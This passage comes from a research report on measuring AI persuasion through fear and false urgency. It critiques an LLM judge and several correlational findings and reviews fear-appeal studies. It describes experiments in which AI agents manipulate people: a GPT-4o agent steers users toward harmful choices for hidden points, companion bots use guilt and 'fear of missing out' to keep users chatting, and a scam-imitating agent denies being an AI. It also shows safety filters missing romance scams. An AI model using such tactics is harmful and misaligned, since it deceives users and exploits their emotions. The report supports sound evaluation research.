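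These figures combine all eight cues, so they don't show how well the judge recognises fear or urgency. A judge that is excellent at detecting appeals to guilt but poor at detecting false deadlines could still score well overall. Fear is likely to be one of the harder cues, because the judge has to determine whether a danger is exaggerated. For a claim about the effect of Medicaid work requirements, that requires knowledge of health policy as well as the ability to recognise alarming language.

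The researchers also built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with up to 100 per cue. This was a sensible way to study borderline cases, but it can't reveal cues that the earlier judge failed to flag. If that judge regularly failed to flag quiet, factual-sounding exaggerations, for example, the set would not include them.

A judge that scores well on a validation set can also make many errors in real conversations, where a particular cue may be rare. If the three published figures are simple totals, nearly two-fifths of the clear examples contained the cue in question. Suppose instead that false urgency occurs in 1 of every 100 responses. In 10,000 responses, a judge that catches 94 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would find 94 of the 100 real cases and raise 99 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be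 wrong.

Random errors in the judge's labels usually weaken a correlation, but errors that depend on the participant could create one. For example, a judge that can see the participant's replies may be more likely to mark a response as fearmongering if the participant objects that the chatbot is exaggerating. The objection would then raise the fear count without any change in what the model wrote.

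An evaluator can check for these problems by having experts label a random sample of ordinary responses, including ones that the judge passed. The sample has to be large, because a cue that occurs once in 100 responses would appear in only about 20 of 2,000 labelled responses, which is barely enough for a rough estimate of recall. The evaluator should report precision and recall separately for fear and urgency.

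#### The missing result on urgency

For their correlation analysis, Akbulut and colleagues kept only cues with more than 150 observations. In their written results, they report significant correlations for four cues: fear, guilt, othering and maligning, and "doubt in environment", which means undermining someone's confidence in other people or institutions such as the news media. They don't mention false urgency there, so readers can't tell from the text whether it was too rare to include or was included and showed no significant correlation. The study therefore has either no result on urgency or a weak one, and neither would justify telling a regulator that false deadlines don't work.

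The policy task was also poorly suited to measuring the effect of urgency. The model might have said that time was running out for high-speed rail, but participants faced no deadline for deciding and lost nothing by staying undecided. The researchers also barred them from leaving the browser window during the study, to stop them looking up the invented organisations, so no one could check the model's claims, whether or not it hurried them. If a false deadline persuades people mainly by reducing the time they spend checking, this task could not have shown its effect.

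### Why the correlation does not show that fear fails

Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations that contained a particular cue with conversations that didn't. People were less likely to change their beliefs or actions in the model's favour when it had used fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs when it had used othering or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are the corrected results, as an earlier version of the paper contained a data-filtering error.

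The finding about behaviour adds less than it seems to. The petition always matched the person's final rating, so anyone who stayed opposed could not sign the petition for the model's side. A tactic associated with fewer changes of belief would therefore tend to be associated with fewer signatures, even if it had no separate effect on willingness to act.

These correlations may also be very small. About 2,400 people talked to the model about policy, though each belief measure applies to only some of them. In samples of this size, the smallest correlation that counts as significant at the researchers' threshold is about 0.04 to 0.06, and a correlation of 0.05 explains 0.25% of the variation in an outcome. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. With eight cues and four outcomes, there could be as many as 32, of which one or two would look significant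 by chance. The results should be treated as exploratory, which is how Akbulut and colleagues present them.

Even a large correlation would not explain why the model used fear in some conversations and not in others. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but within each condition the model's choice of cue could depend on how the conversation was going. If someone rejects three factual arguments, for example, the model may try a frightening one next. Fear would then be more common in conversations where persuasion was already failing.

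An invented example shows how misleading this can be. The model talks to 100 people who are open to its position and 100 who are resistant, and it uses fear with 20 of the open people and 60 of the resistant ones. Fear raises the chance of belief change by 5 percentage points in each group.

| Group | With fear | Without fear |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 11 of 20 change (55%) | 40 of 80 change (50%) |
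| Resistant | 9 of 60 change (15%) | 4 of 40 change (10%) |
| Both groups together | 20 of 80 change (25%) | 44 of 120 change (37%) |

In this example, fear makes people in both groups more likely to change their minds. If the model had used fear with everybody, 35 per cent would have changed their minds, compared with 30 per cent if it had used fear with nobody. But in the combined figures fear appears to cut belief change from 37 per cent to 25 per cent, because three-quarters of the people who heard a frightening message were resistant to begin with, compared with a third of those who didn't. The correlation between fear and belief change is about −0.12, which would easily be statistically significant in a study the size of the policy trial.

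Statisticians call this problem confounding. Something else, here the person's resistance, affects both the use of fear and the outcome. The policy studies offer several likely confounders:

- People who start far from the midpoint are harder to flip, and may draw more forceful arguments from the model.
- People who keep objecting may have longer conversations, which give the model more chances to use a cue.
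- Some positions are easier to defend with frightening claims. A model arguing against facial recognition can describe a wrongful arrest, while one arguing for cuts to public broadcasting has less to work with. The two positions may also differ in how easily people accept them.
- Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures, and the model may also have used fear at different rates in the three countries.

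A plain correlation doesn't adjust for any of these. The model used more cues under explicit steering, where slightly more people changed their minds, so combining the two conditions may instead have made the cues look slightly more effective than they were.

The positive correlations need the same caution. A model may disparage an out-group mainly when the participant has already started complaining about it, and that participant may be easy to persuade. King says that certain tactics "may be more likely" to result in harmful outcomes and calls for further research. The results don't support a stronger claim than that, so it would be a mistake to use them to rank the eight cues by danger.

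### The case that fear did backfire

The negative correlation may still be a real effect. It is hard to frighten people convincingly about a rail project or a tax on school fees, and an exaggerated warning may make them trust the speaker less. People also seem to recognise heavy-handed tactics, which makes it possible to resist them. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues asked 164 people in the UK about conversational techniques for influencing others. Participants saw manipulative and coercive techniques as harmful and overt, and persuasive ones as less harmful and more covert. Research on fear appeals also suggests that a frightened person who sees no effective way to respond may dismiss the message.

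The participants' ratings in the policy studies give this reading some support. They rated the explicitly steered model 3.50 out of 5 for balance, compared with 3.70 for the other model, and were slightly less inclined to think that its main priority was helping them. With nearly 1,200 people in each group, the difference in balance is unlikely to be due to chance. However, they found the two models equally helpful and enjoyable, so they may have noticed some bias but not minded it. The ratings also cover the whole conversation, so it isn't possible to tell from them whether appeals to fear, guilt or something else made participants notice the bias.

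The totals could also be the same as in the invented example if fear had actually backfired. If the model had used fear with 40 people from each group, and fear had lowered belief change by about 12 points in both, the combined figures would again be 25 per cent with fear and 37 per cent without. The totals alone can't show whether fear drives people away or the model mostly uses it on people who were already unlikely to agree.

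The comparison between the steering conditions doesn't settle the question either. Explicit steering was associated with slightly more flips, although backfire alone would predict fewer. But suppose the explicit instructions led the model to use fear in 20 more of every 100 conversations, and fear lowered the chance of a flip by 12 percentage points in each of those. The overall flip rate would fall by only 2.4 points, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison, and a gain from othering or false promises could easily hide it.

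A direct test would randomly assign participants to a frightening or non-frightening version of the same argument, so that resistant people are equally likely to receive either. If fear backfires, belief change will be lower in the group that receives the frightening version, but if the correlation came from how the model tends to use fear, the gap will disappear or reverse. The test would also need to measure how afraid participants felt.

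Researchers could learn a good deal from the existing transcripts before running a new trial. Akbulut and colleagues recorded each person's starting position, so the simplest step is to compare people who shared a starting position, argued about the same issue and were urged in the same direction. If the negative correlation is much weaker in these comparisons, much of it probably came from which people the model used the tactics on.

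The order of events within each conversation would also help separate the confounding and backfire accounts. If confounding explains the pattern, people should start objecting before the first appeal to fear, whereas if the appeals backfire, people who had been asking friendly questions should turn hostile or accuse the chatbot of scaremongering afterwards. A researcher could match conversations that had gone equally badly up to the fourth message, then compare those in which the fifth contained an appeal to fear with those in which it didn't. In future studies, asking for a quick rating every few turns would sharpen the comparison, although repeated questions might make people more guarded.

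Neither analysis would be as convincing as random assignment, because a model can respond to signs of resistance that researchers fail to code. Neither would show whether fear works differently on someone with real savings at risk. Even if a developer found that fear backfires on average, it would still have reason to count fear tactics, because of the process harm and because the same message could frighten a minority of people into agreeing.

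## Interpreting other experiments in which AI applied emotional pressure

Apart from Google DeepMind's trial, four experiments from 2025 come closest to showing how emotional pressure from an AI model affects people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested agents that gave advice while pursuing a hidden goal. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied chatbots that try to stop people leaving. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, had language models add emotional wording to bad arguments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, imitated part of a romance scam. Several of the effects were large, but none of the papers reports the effect of fear or urgency alone.

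| Study | What the researchers compared | Outcome | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | A neutral agent, one with a hidden goal, and one with a hidden goal and a list of tactics | Ratings of options in invented scenarios | Assumed, not measured |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Six replies to a goodbye | Time, messages and words after the goodbye | Varied in the replies; anger, guilt, curiosity and enjoyment measured, but not fear |
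| Chen and colleagues | Bad arguments with and without emotional wording | Recognising the error | Varied in the wording; strongest felt emotion measured |
| Gressel and colleagues | An AI partner and a human partner | Trust; installing an app | Assumed; only trust and connection measured |

### A hidden goal and very little urgency

Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people either fictional shopping decisions or fictional personal problems. In one scenario, somebody wanted a fitness tracker within a set budget and could choose from four unbranded products. One met the request, one resembled an online scam, one cost too much, and one was cheap at first but required a subscription. Each personal problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend, came with one constructive response and three that tend to make things worse. Participants rated every option on a ten-point scale, talked to an agent built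 on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three agents. The neutral agent was instructed to give unbiased help. The manipulative agent's instructions offered it 100 points for steering the person towards a particular harmful option, 50 for another and nothing for the best one. The third agent had the same goal and a list of eleven manipulation strategies.

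In the shopping scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 28 per cent of decisions with the neutral agent, 61 per cent with the manipulative agent and 60 per cent with the agent that had the list. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the first two.) For personal problems, they switched in 13 per cent of decisions with the neutral agent and about 42 per cent with each of the other two. Moving from one harmful option to another also counted as a switch.

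A gap of about 30 percentage points is strong evidence that an agent with a hidden goal can worsen people's choices, at least hypothetical ones, but it doesn't show how the agent did it. The list made no visible difference, but the comparison is too imprecise to show that tactics such as urgency add nothing. A rough 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published percentages, extends about 13 points either side of the observed difference, and would probably be wider if it accounted for each person making three decisions. The agent without the list may also have used many of the same tactics unprompted. Readers can't check this, because the researchers published tactic counts only for the agent with the list.

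Even that agent hardly used urgency, which appeared in 3.0 per cent of its replies about shopping and 0.3 per cent of its replies about personal problems. Given the number of people and the average length of their conversations, that comes to roughly 37 urgent messages about shopping and four about personal problems. These are too few to estimate the effect of urgency, even if the researchers had chosen at random who received them. The study provides even less evidence about fear, which isn't on its list of strategies. The paper uses "emotional" to describe the subject of the decisions about personal problems, and the researchers didn't ask participants what they felt.

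The low rate of urgency is also a poor guide to how often a model would rush someone in real life, because an invented shopper loses nothing when an invented offer ends. Instead of urgency, the agent mostly used pleasant associations, such as asking people to imagine how happy a product would make them. The researchers also excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, which was a sensible protection but may have removed some of the people an alarming message would affect most.

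### Emotional messages and what people felt

De Freitas and colleagues first tested six companion apps that people already use. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Five of the apps together answered 37 per cent of these goodbyes with guilt, pressure or another tactic to keep the user from leaving. The sixth, designed for wellbeing, never did.

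The researchers then tested five of the tactics in an experiment with 1,178 people and analysed data from 1,161 of them. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a goodbye the researchers had written, and received one of six replies at random. Participants could then leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

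| Reply to the goodbye | Time after it | Messages after it | Intention to quit, 0–100 (later experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| The chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

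All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, by 0.38 to 1.02 standard deviations. The most effective was "fear of missing out", which is not a fear appeal despite its name, so its result is not evidence about fear. Jessie said, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which describes no threat. In the sample of subsequent conversations that the researchers read, every participant who had answered this message showed curiosity.

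Participants also rated how angry, curious and guilty the reply made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. In the statistical analysis, curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the missing-out reply. Anger was linked to extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not to extra time, which is consistent with people writing a short, irritated answer and then leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. These links are weaker evidence than the effects of the replies, because the researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings. Participants also gave their ratings after they had finished, so someone who had stayed five minutes might have concluded from this that they had been curious.

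Most people who stayed longer still wanted to leave. In 250 conversations in which participants wrote back, about 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to go and 43 per cent answered politely. Some of the extra time may reflect ordinary manners, because the neutral reply was a complete goodbye that needed no answer, while the other five invited or demanded one. A neutral reply that asked a bland question, perhaps about the weather, would have made a fairer comparison.

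The restraint reply, in which Jessie pretended to grab the user by the arm, is the closest of the six to a threat. About a third of those who answered it objected, and one asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. But without a fear rating, we can't tell who was frightened and who was annoyed or amused. The experiment also didn't test the kind of urgency a false deadline creates, because the replies were meant to delay a departure, not speed up a decision.

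The intention-to-quit ratings suggest that complaints may not reveal manipulation. Needy and forceful replies made people want to quit the app, but the missing-out reply didn't, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that watched only for cancellations would notice the forceful replies but miss the missing-out reply, which was the tactic that worked best.

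#### Emotional wording and faulty reasoning

Chen and colleagues did include fear among the emotions they tested. They took 200 short arguments that contained a logical fallacy, such as a sweeping conclusion from a single case, and had four language models rewrite them to evoke anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise. Of the 800 new versions, 139 were meant to evoke fear. Three crowdworkers read each argument and chose which of five fallacies it contained, if any. They also reported the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was.

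Readers identified about 91 per cent of the original arguments as fallacious, but only 86 per cent of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the fallacy in the emotional versions. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell 14.5 per cent, from 0.56 to about 0.48. They rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. The emotional wording made errors harder to identify without making the arguments much more persuasive, so an evaluation that measured only agreement would have missed most of the effect.

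All the original arguments were fallacious, which makes the fall in detection harder to interpret. Readers may have become worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, or they may have become less willing to call any argument faulty. Testing sound arguments rewritten in the same emotional style would distinguish between these explanations.

The average also combines all six emotions. Chen and colleagues didn't analyse the effect of each intended emotion because the models often failed to evoke it. In a preliminary check, human judges saw a different emotion from the intended one in 74 per cent of cases. In the main study, readers reported no emotion in nearly half of their ratings, and fear was the emotion they reported least often. Because the study randomised only attempts to cause fear, it can't show what effect successful attempts had.

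Readers who reported fear had an F1 score of 0.28, compared with 0.44 for those who reported no emotion. This is the most relevant figure in the four papers to the idea that fear weakens reasoning, but it is a correlation. Someone who misses the flaw in an alarming argument has more reason to fear its conclusion, so the mistake may have caused the fear. Some arguments may also be more frightening and harder to classify.

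### Compliance through trust

Romance-baiting scammers spend weeks befriending someone before they ask for money. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, then imitated the trust-building stage in an experiment with 22 participants. For a week, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a person the researchers had trained for six hours, and the other was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. Participants didn't know that one of their partners was an AI.

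On the seventh day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (about four). Participants also reported more trust in the AI, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007).

The result for compliance is less certain, and the paper gives no test statistic for it. Because every participant heard both requests, the result of the right test depends on how many people complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. With any less overlap, the p-value rises to 0.07 or more, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app it claimed to have helped improve, while the human recommended a puzzle app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled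 withdrew before the end, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study.

Still, the experiment suggests that an AI could plausibly gain compliance without fear or urgency. Participants called the AI a good listener and sent it most of their messages. Its script did include emotional pressure, such as claiming to be ill on the fourth day to win sympathy. But the researchers didn't vary that tactic or measure the sympathy it produced, so the difference between 46 and 18 per cent is an effect of the partner as a whole.

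An evaluator who counted only fear and urgency cues would probably score this agent near zero. Gressel and colleagues found a similar gap in existing safety filters. They generated conversations that imitated different scams and ran them through Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter. It flagged 98 per cent of the tax scams, which used urgent and threatening language, but only 2 per cent of the romance-baiting conversations, and those for the wrong reasons. The filter may have reacted more to explicit signs of fraud than to the urgency. Filters from OpenAI and Google failed to detect either kind of scam.

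In real romance-baiting, senior staff take over once the victim trusts the scammer, and they press for larger and faster investments. The researchers didn't simulate this stage. The order matters for evaluation because trust may make a false deadline more believable. The woman with £40,000 might ignore a midnight deadline from a chatbot she has just met, but act on the same deadline after a week of good advice. A trial that introduced the deadline in a ten-minute first conversation could miss that effect.

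Some evidence suggests that emotional tactics can work without a long relationship. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that the missing-out reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. But ten more minutes of conversation isn't comparable to a week of daily messages, and people may need much less trust to become curious about an unfinished sentence than to make a decision about savings.

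### Whether any trial varied fear or urgency alone

The four experiments show that AI models can worsen hypothetical choices, keep people in conversations they want to end, and make faulty reasoning harder to identify. They also suggest, from a small sample, that an AI can win enough trust to get people to do what it asks. The best-supported explanations are hidden goals, curiosity, anger and trust. These results give evaluators good reason to measure behaviour and a wide range of feelings, but they do not estimate how much more harm a model would do by frightening or hurrying people.

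Some newer trials varied emotion more directly. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 360 people to one of eight chatbots that discussed giving to charity. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People who talked to the pessimistic ones felt worse and considered them less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to donate more. The evidence on donations is weak, because the chatbot's overall personality had no clear effect on them. But if the tendency is real, a chatbot can worsen people's mood and lose their trust while still influencing them, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that people will resist a chatbot they dislike. Pessimism differs from fear, however, since a gloomy description of a charity's work doesn't threaten the reader.

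The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues had no strategy designed around fear or a deadline, but unlike most of this research, it checked whether each strategy produced the state it was meant to produce, such as emotion or a sense of commitment. Participants rated how strongly they had experienced that state, and the ratings showed that the strategies had broadly worked as intended.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines whether a chatbot that helped people reflect on their choices pressured them to decide. In this audit, the researchers checked whether the chatbot kept asking people to choose, endorsed options as it asked, and asked again when they hesitated. The original trial compared the chatbot with the same questions in a different medium, so it did not vary pressure by itself.

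No randomised trial that isolated the effect of fear or urgency in AI messages had been found by early December 2026, though research on phishing, health messages or online shopping may contain one. Such a trial is feasible because the petition study's design could include one prompt that uses fear and another that uses a false deadline, along with ratings of how afraid and hurried participants felt.

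## Varying fear and checking that people felt it

Telling a model to use fear doesn't ensure that anyone becomes afraid, as Chen and colleagues showed with their rewritten arguments. An evaluator has to find messages that frighten people and check that participants felt afraid. Psychologists have run experiments on frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly with health warnings, and their results can help evaluators design similar experiments with chatbots.

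### Theories of how fear persuades

One of the main theories of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte published in 1992. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) describes it as a balance between perceived threat and perceived efficacy. People who read a warning judge the threat by how serious the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). They judge efficacy by whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

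If people believe in both the threat and the remedy, they try to reduce the danger, usually by following the advice. If they believe in the threat but not the remedy, they try to reduce their fear instead. They may avoid the message, deny it, push it out of their minds or find a reason it doesn't apply to them.

The alarming chatbot's advice to the woman with £40,000 fits this model closely. A collapsing fund is a serious harm, and the story about people her age losing their homes makes it personal. The chatbot implies that moving the money would protect it, and an online transfer is easy. If it had told her that the fund had already frozen withdrawals, she would have had no way to protect her money, and under Witte's model she might have closed the window and tried not to think about it.

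The economist George Loewenstein gives a different explanation, in which strong feelings push people towards whatever would satisfy them immediately. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) describes how later researchers applied this idea to scams and proposed that arousal draws attention to the promised reward and away from signs of deception. In one study of a phishing email, people who paid more attention to its emotional content put less effort into reading it, noticed fewer warning signs and were more likely to reply.

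These theories have different implications for manipulation. On Witte's account, the woman moves her money because she has judged, from false information, that this will protect her. On Loewenstein's, she moves it because she has stopped checking, which more clearly shows a weakened capacity to reason. An evaluator could partly separate the two by varying the quality of the remedy. Frightened people who reject a remedy that obviously wouldn't work are still evaluating the advice, but if fear makes them accept good and bad remedies alike, it has probably weakened their scrutiny. Arousal may not always do this, since Kircanski and colleagues also describe a theory in which it strengthens attention to whatever already matters to the person, which could include their doubts.

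The type of emotion matters as well as its strength. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activating, but they had opposite effects in a 2003 experiment by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, which Kircanski and colleagues cite. Angry people judged risks more optimistically and made riskier choices, while fearful people were more pessimistic and cautious. Lerner and the psychologist Dacher Keltner attribute this to the judgements that accompany each emotion, which people carry into their next decision. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, whereas anger comes with a sense of more certainty and control.

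The chatbot's scare might therefore partly undermine its advice. Fear gives the woman a reason to leave her current fund, but it should also make a volatile technology fund less attractive. A trial that paired fear with a risky investment could find little effect, even if the same fear would have led people to move their money into a "safe" account controlled by a fraudster. Evaluators should recommend an action that looks safe, or test a safe-looking action and a risky one separately.

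### What experiments on fear appeals have found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of the subject, combined 127 papers containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a message designed to be frightening, while the comparison group saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.35). The average person who saw a frightening message therefore ended up further in the recommended direction than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

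Results varied widely between studies. Some features of the message and the recommended action went with larger effects:

| Feature | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| The message says that the action works, that people can do it, or both | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| The action is needed only once | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| The message stresses both severity and susceptibility (compared with neither) | 0.39 | 0.12 |

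Fear appeals also worked slightly better in samples with more women. The result for one-off actions is particularly relevant to the savings example because a single transfer is more like a vaccination than a lifelong diet. But these are comparisons between studies, so messages about one-off actions may have worked better for some other reason.

In the 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message was no more persuasive than the moderately frightening one. The difference was −0.05, but the interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so either could still be meaningfully more persuasive. This gives evaluators a reason to start with a moderately frightening message.

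#### Whether the message has to work on fear

Tannenbaum and colleagues compared people by what they saw, not by how afraid they felt. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of felt fear, and in those the frightening messages raised it by one standard deviation on average. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, likewise found a strong correlation (0.64) between seeing a threatening road-safety message and reporting fear. Messages can evidently frighten people, but these results don't establish that the fear is what persuades them.

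A warning about tetanus may frighten people, disgust them and teach them something about tetanus, and any of these could lead them to get vaccinated. When a study had several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred the one that saw no message, so some of the 0.29 effect may come from learning about a danger rather than from fear. If researchers used that figure to predict how much adding fear would strengthen an argument an AI model was already making, their estimate could be too high.

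#### Whether the remedy has to be effective or easy

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at what fear appeals say about the recommended action, using 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. They counted only effects on intentions and behaviour, which averaged 0.31. Fear appeals that said the action worked had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't address whether it worked. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no detectable difference.

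However, about two-thirds of the messages didn't mention people's ability to act, and only one suitable experiment varied this information separately from information about whether the action worked, so the result is too imprecise to show that ease doesn't matter. Still, evaluators have better evidence for making the remedy sound effective than for making it sound easy.

### The case against fear appeals

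Gerjo Kok and colleagues, the best-known recent critics of fear appeals, argued in 2018 that people use them because they seem intuitively right, although they work only in rare cases and often make people defensive. Several researchers published replies, and part of the disagreement is about which outcomes to count. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, found an effect on behaviour of only 0.11 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. That estimate came from eight comparisons, so it is weak evidence that fear appeals fail to change behaviour. But it is a good reason not to use 0.29, which includes attitudes and intentions, to predict how many people would move their savings.

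There is less support for the claim that fear makes people do the opposite of what a message recommends. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals significantly backfired. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) did find that they could produce defensive avoidance and resistance as well as acceptance. But Bigsby and Albarracín found a positive average effect of 0.23 even across 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on its own remedy. We would expect more rejection than that from Witte's model, although a positive average can still include a minority who respond defensively.

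Moussaoui and colleagues tried to observe these reactions directly with a Red Cross online course about preventing chronic disease. They randomly assigned participants, mostly in Mexico, to see only the health threats, the threats followed by advice on coping, or the advice followed by the threats. They found no significant differences between the versions, but each group had only 67 to 84 people. Every version also included the threats, so the study couldn't show what effect the threats themselves had.

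How they cleaned their data may also have hidden the reaction they were looking for. They excluded 45 people who spent less than five seconds on a page of text or video. This is a common way to remove careless participants, but someone who skips a frightening video may be avoiding it, as Witte's model predicts. Evaluators should record skipping as an outcome.

Results for vaccination messages are more mixed. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 papers. Of the 38 studies that measured intentions, 18 reported a significant positive effect and four reported a negligible or negative one. This count is hard to interpret because a study with 100 people in each of two groups would detect an effect of 0.29 only about half the time. The review also includes messages about what people lose by not being vaccinated, and these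 messages needn't be frightening.

#### Persuasion techniques in five countries

*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Nohlen, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland rated true and false statements about climate change, presented with or without a persuasion technique. Overall, the techniques lowered agreement, which seems at first to support the critics. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes the drop as small in a 2025 brief on the experiment, *Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information*.

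The seven techniques were appeals to authority, black-and-white reasoning, sowing doubt, name-calling, stock phrases that shut down discussion, appeals to popularity and loaded language. None was a fear appeal. On average, the techniques lowered agreement with true claims but had no significant effect on agreement with false ones. But appeals to authority and black-and-white reasoning made people more likely to agree with false claims, while name-calling and stock phrases reduced agreement with both true and false claims.

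Participants' existing views may explain part of this. According to the JRC, 92 per cent already accepted that climate change is happening, so agreement with true statements had more room to fall than to rise. The techniques also relied on short, standard phrases such as "There is no middle ground", which readers may resist more easily than a conversation that adapts to them.

The experiment is still a reason to be careful with averages, because the effect of one technique can cancel out the effect of another. Testing only true warnings, or only false ones, could be equally misleading.

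### Arousal and misleading advertisements

Kircanski and colleagues tested whether arousal makes people more vulnerable to deceptive offers. They recruited 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40, and randomly assigned them to feel excited, feel angry or otherwise upset, or stay calm.

To produce these states, the researchers adapted a computer game in which players press a key while a star is on the screen to win money or avoid losing it. In the excitement condition, they rigged each round so that players lost a large sum, such as $5, and then gradually won money back while hearing sounds such as applause. In the negative condition, players won a large sum and then gradually lost money while hearing sounds such as booing. In the calm condition, players won or lost little or no money, in silence.

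After each of eight rounds, participants rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt, then looked at an advertisement for 30 seconds. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had judged all eight advertisements misleading. One greatly exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. Participants rated how much they believed a claim in the advertisement and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost were not a concern.

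Both aroused groups were more willing to buy than the calm group, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Older adults' average intention in the calm condition was about 2.8, so the increase still left most people closer to "unlikely" than "likely". Arousal had no detectable effect on belief in the advertisements, but the estimates are imprecise. In the negative condition, the interval for belief runs from about −0.2 to 0.7 points, so belief could have risen as much as intention did. If belief didn't change, a test that measured only belief would have missed the effect on intention.

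An earlier Stanford News article, *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*, suggested that arousal affected only the older group. The paper found that the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the age groups, so it gives little support for restricting fraud warnings to older people.

The experiment is also less informative about fear than its results might suggest. The researchers didn't ask which emotions participants felt, so the negative group may have been angry, anxious or just disappointed. Their feelings came from a game unrelated to the products, whereas a chatbot that warns that a fund is collapsing makes someone afraid about the decision they are making. The participants also didn't buy anything.

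#### Why selecting people by their response can mislead

The half-point difference comes from only 139 of the 231 participants, the "responders" who had reacted to the game as intended. In the two arousing conditions, these were people whose score for the intended kind of arousal had risen by at least 0.5, and in the calm condition, people whose arousal had risen by less than 0.5. The effects were weaker when the researchers included everyone.

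Excluding people whose arousal didn't match their condition undoes much of the benefit of random assignment, which makes the groups similar before the experiment begins. It leaves people who react strongly in the arousing conditions and people who don't in the calm one. If excitable people are also keener shoppers, the remaining groups will differ even if the game had no effect on shopping.

Suppose each condition starts with 100 excitable people, who rate their intention to buy at 4, and 100 placid people, who rate it at 3. The game changes how people feel but not these ratings.

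| | Arousing game | Calm game |
|---|---|---|
| Excitable people kept | 90 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Placid people kept | 20 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Average rating, people kept | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Average rating, everyone | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Selection alone produces a difference of half a point. The shares kept, 55 and 70 per cent, are close to those in the real experiment, though real people probably don't divide so neatly. Kircanski and colleagues found no significant differences between responders and non-responders in the characteristics they measured at the start, which is somewhat reassuring, but they hadn't measured how excitable people were or how much they liked shopping. The selected calm group also had a higher appetite for investment risk than the selected excited group.

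The rule for choosing responders had other problems. The researchers described the cut-off of 0.5 as set in advance, but they calculated it from the average responses in their own data. Their score for negative arousal also combined high arousal with low mood. Someone whose mood fell by one point while their arousal stayed the same would gain about 0.7 on this score and count as a responder. Some people in the negative group may therefore have been gloomier without being more aroused.

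The main analysis should keep all participants in their assigned groups, whether or not they felt the intended emotion. Evaluators can report an exploratory analysis of those who did, but there are better methods for estimating an effect when only some people become afraid.

### Writing frightening and neutral versions

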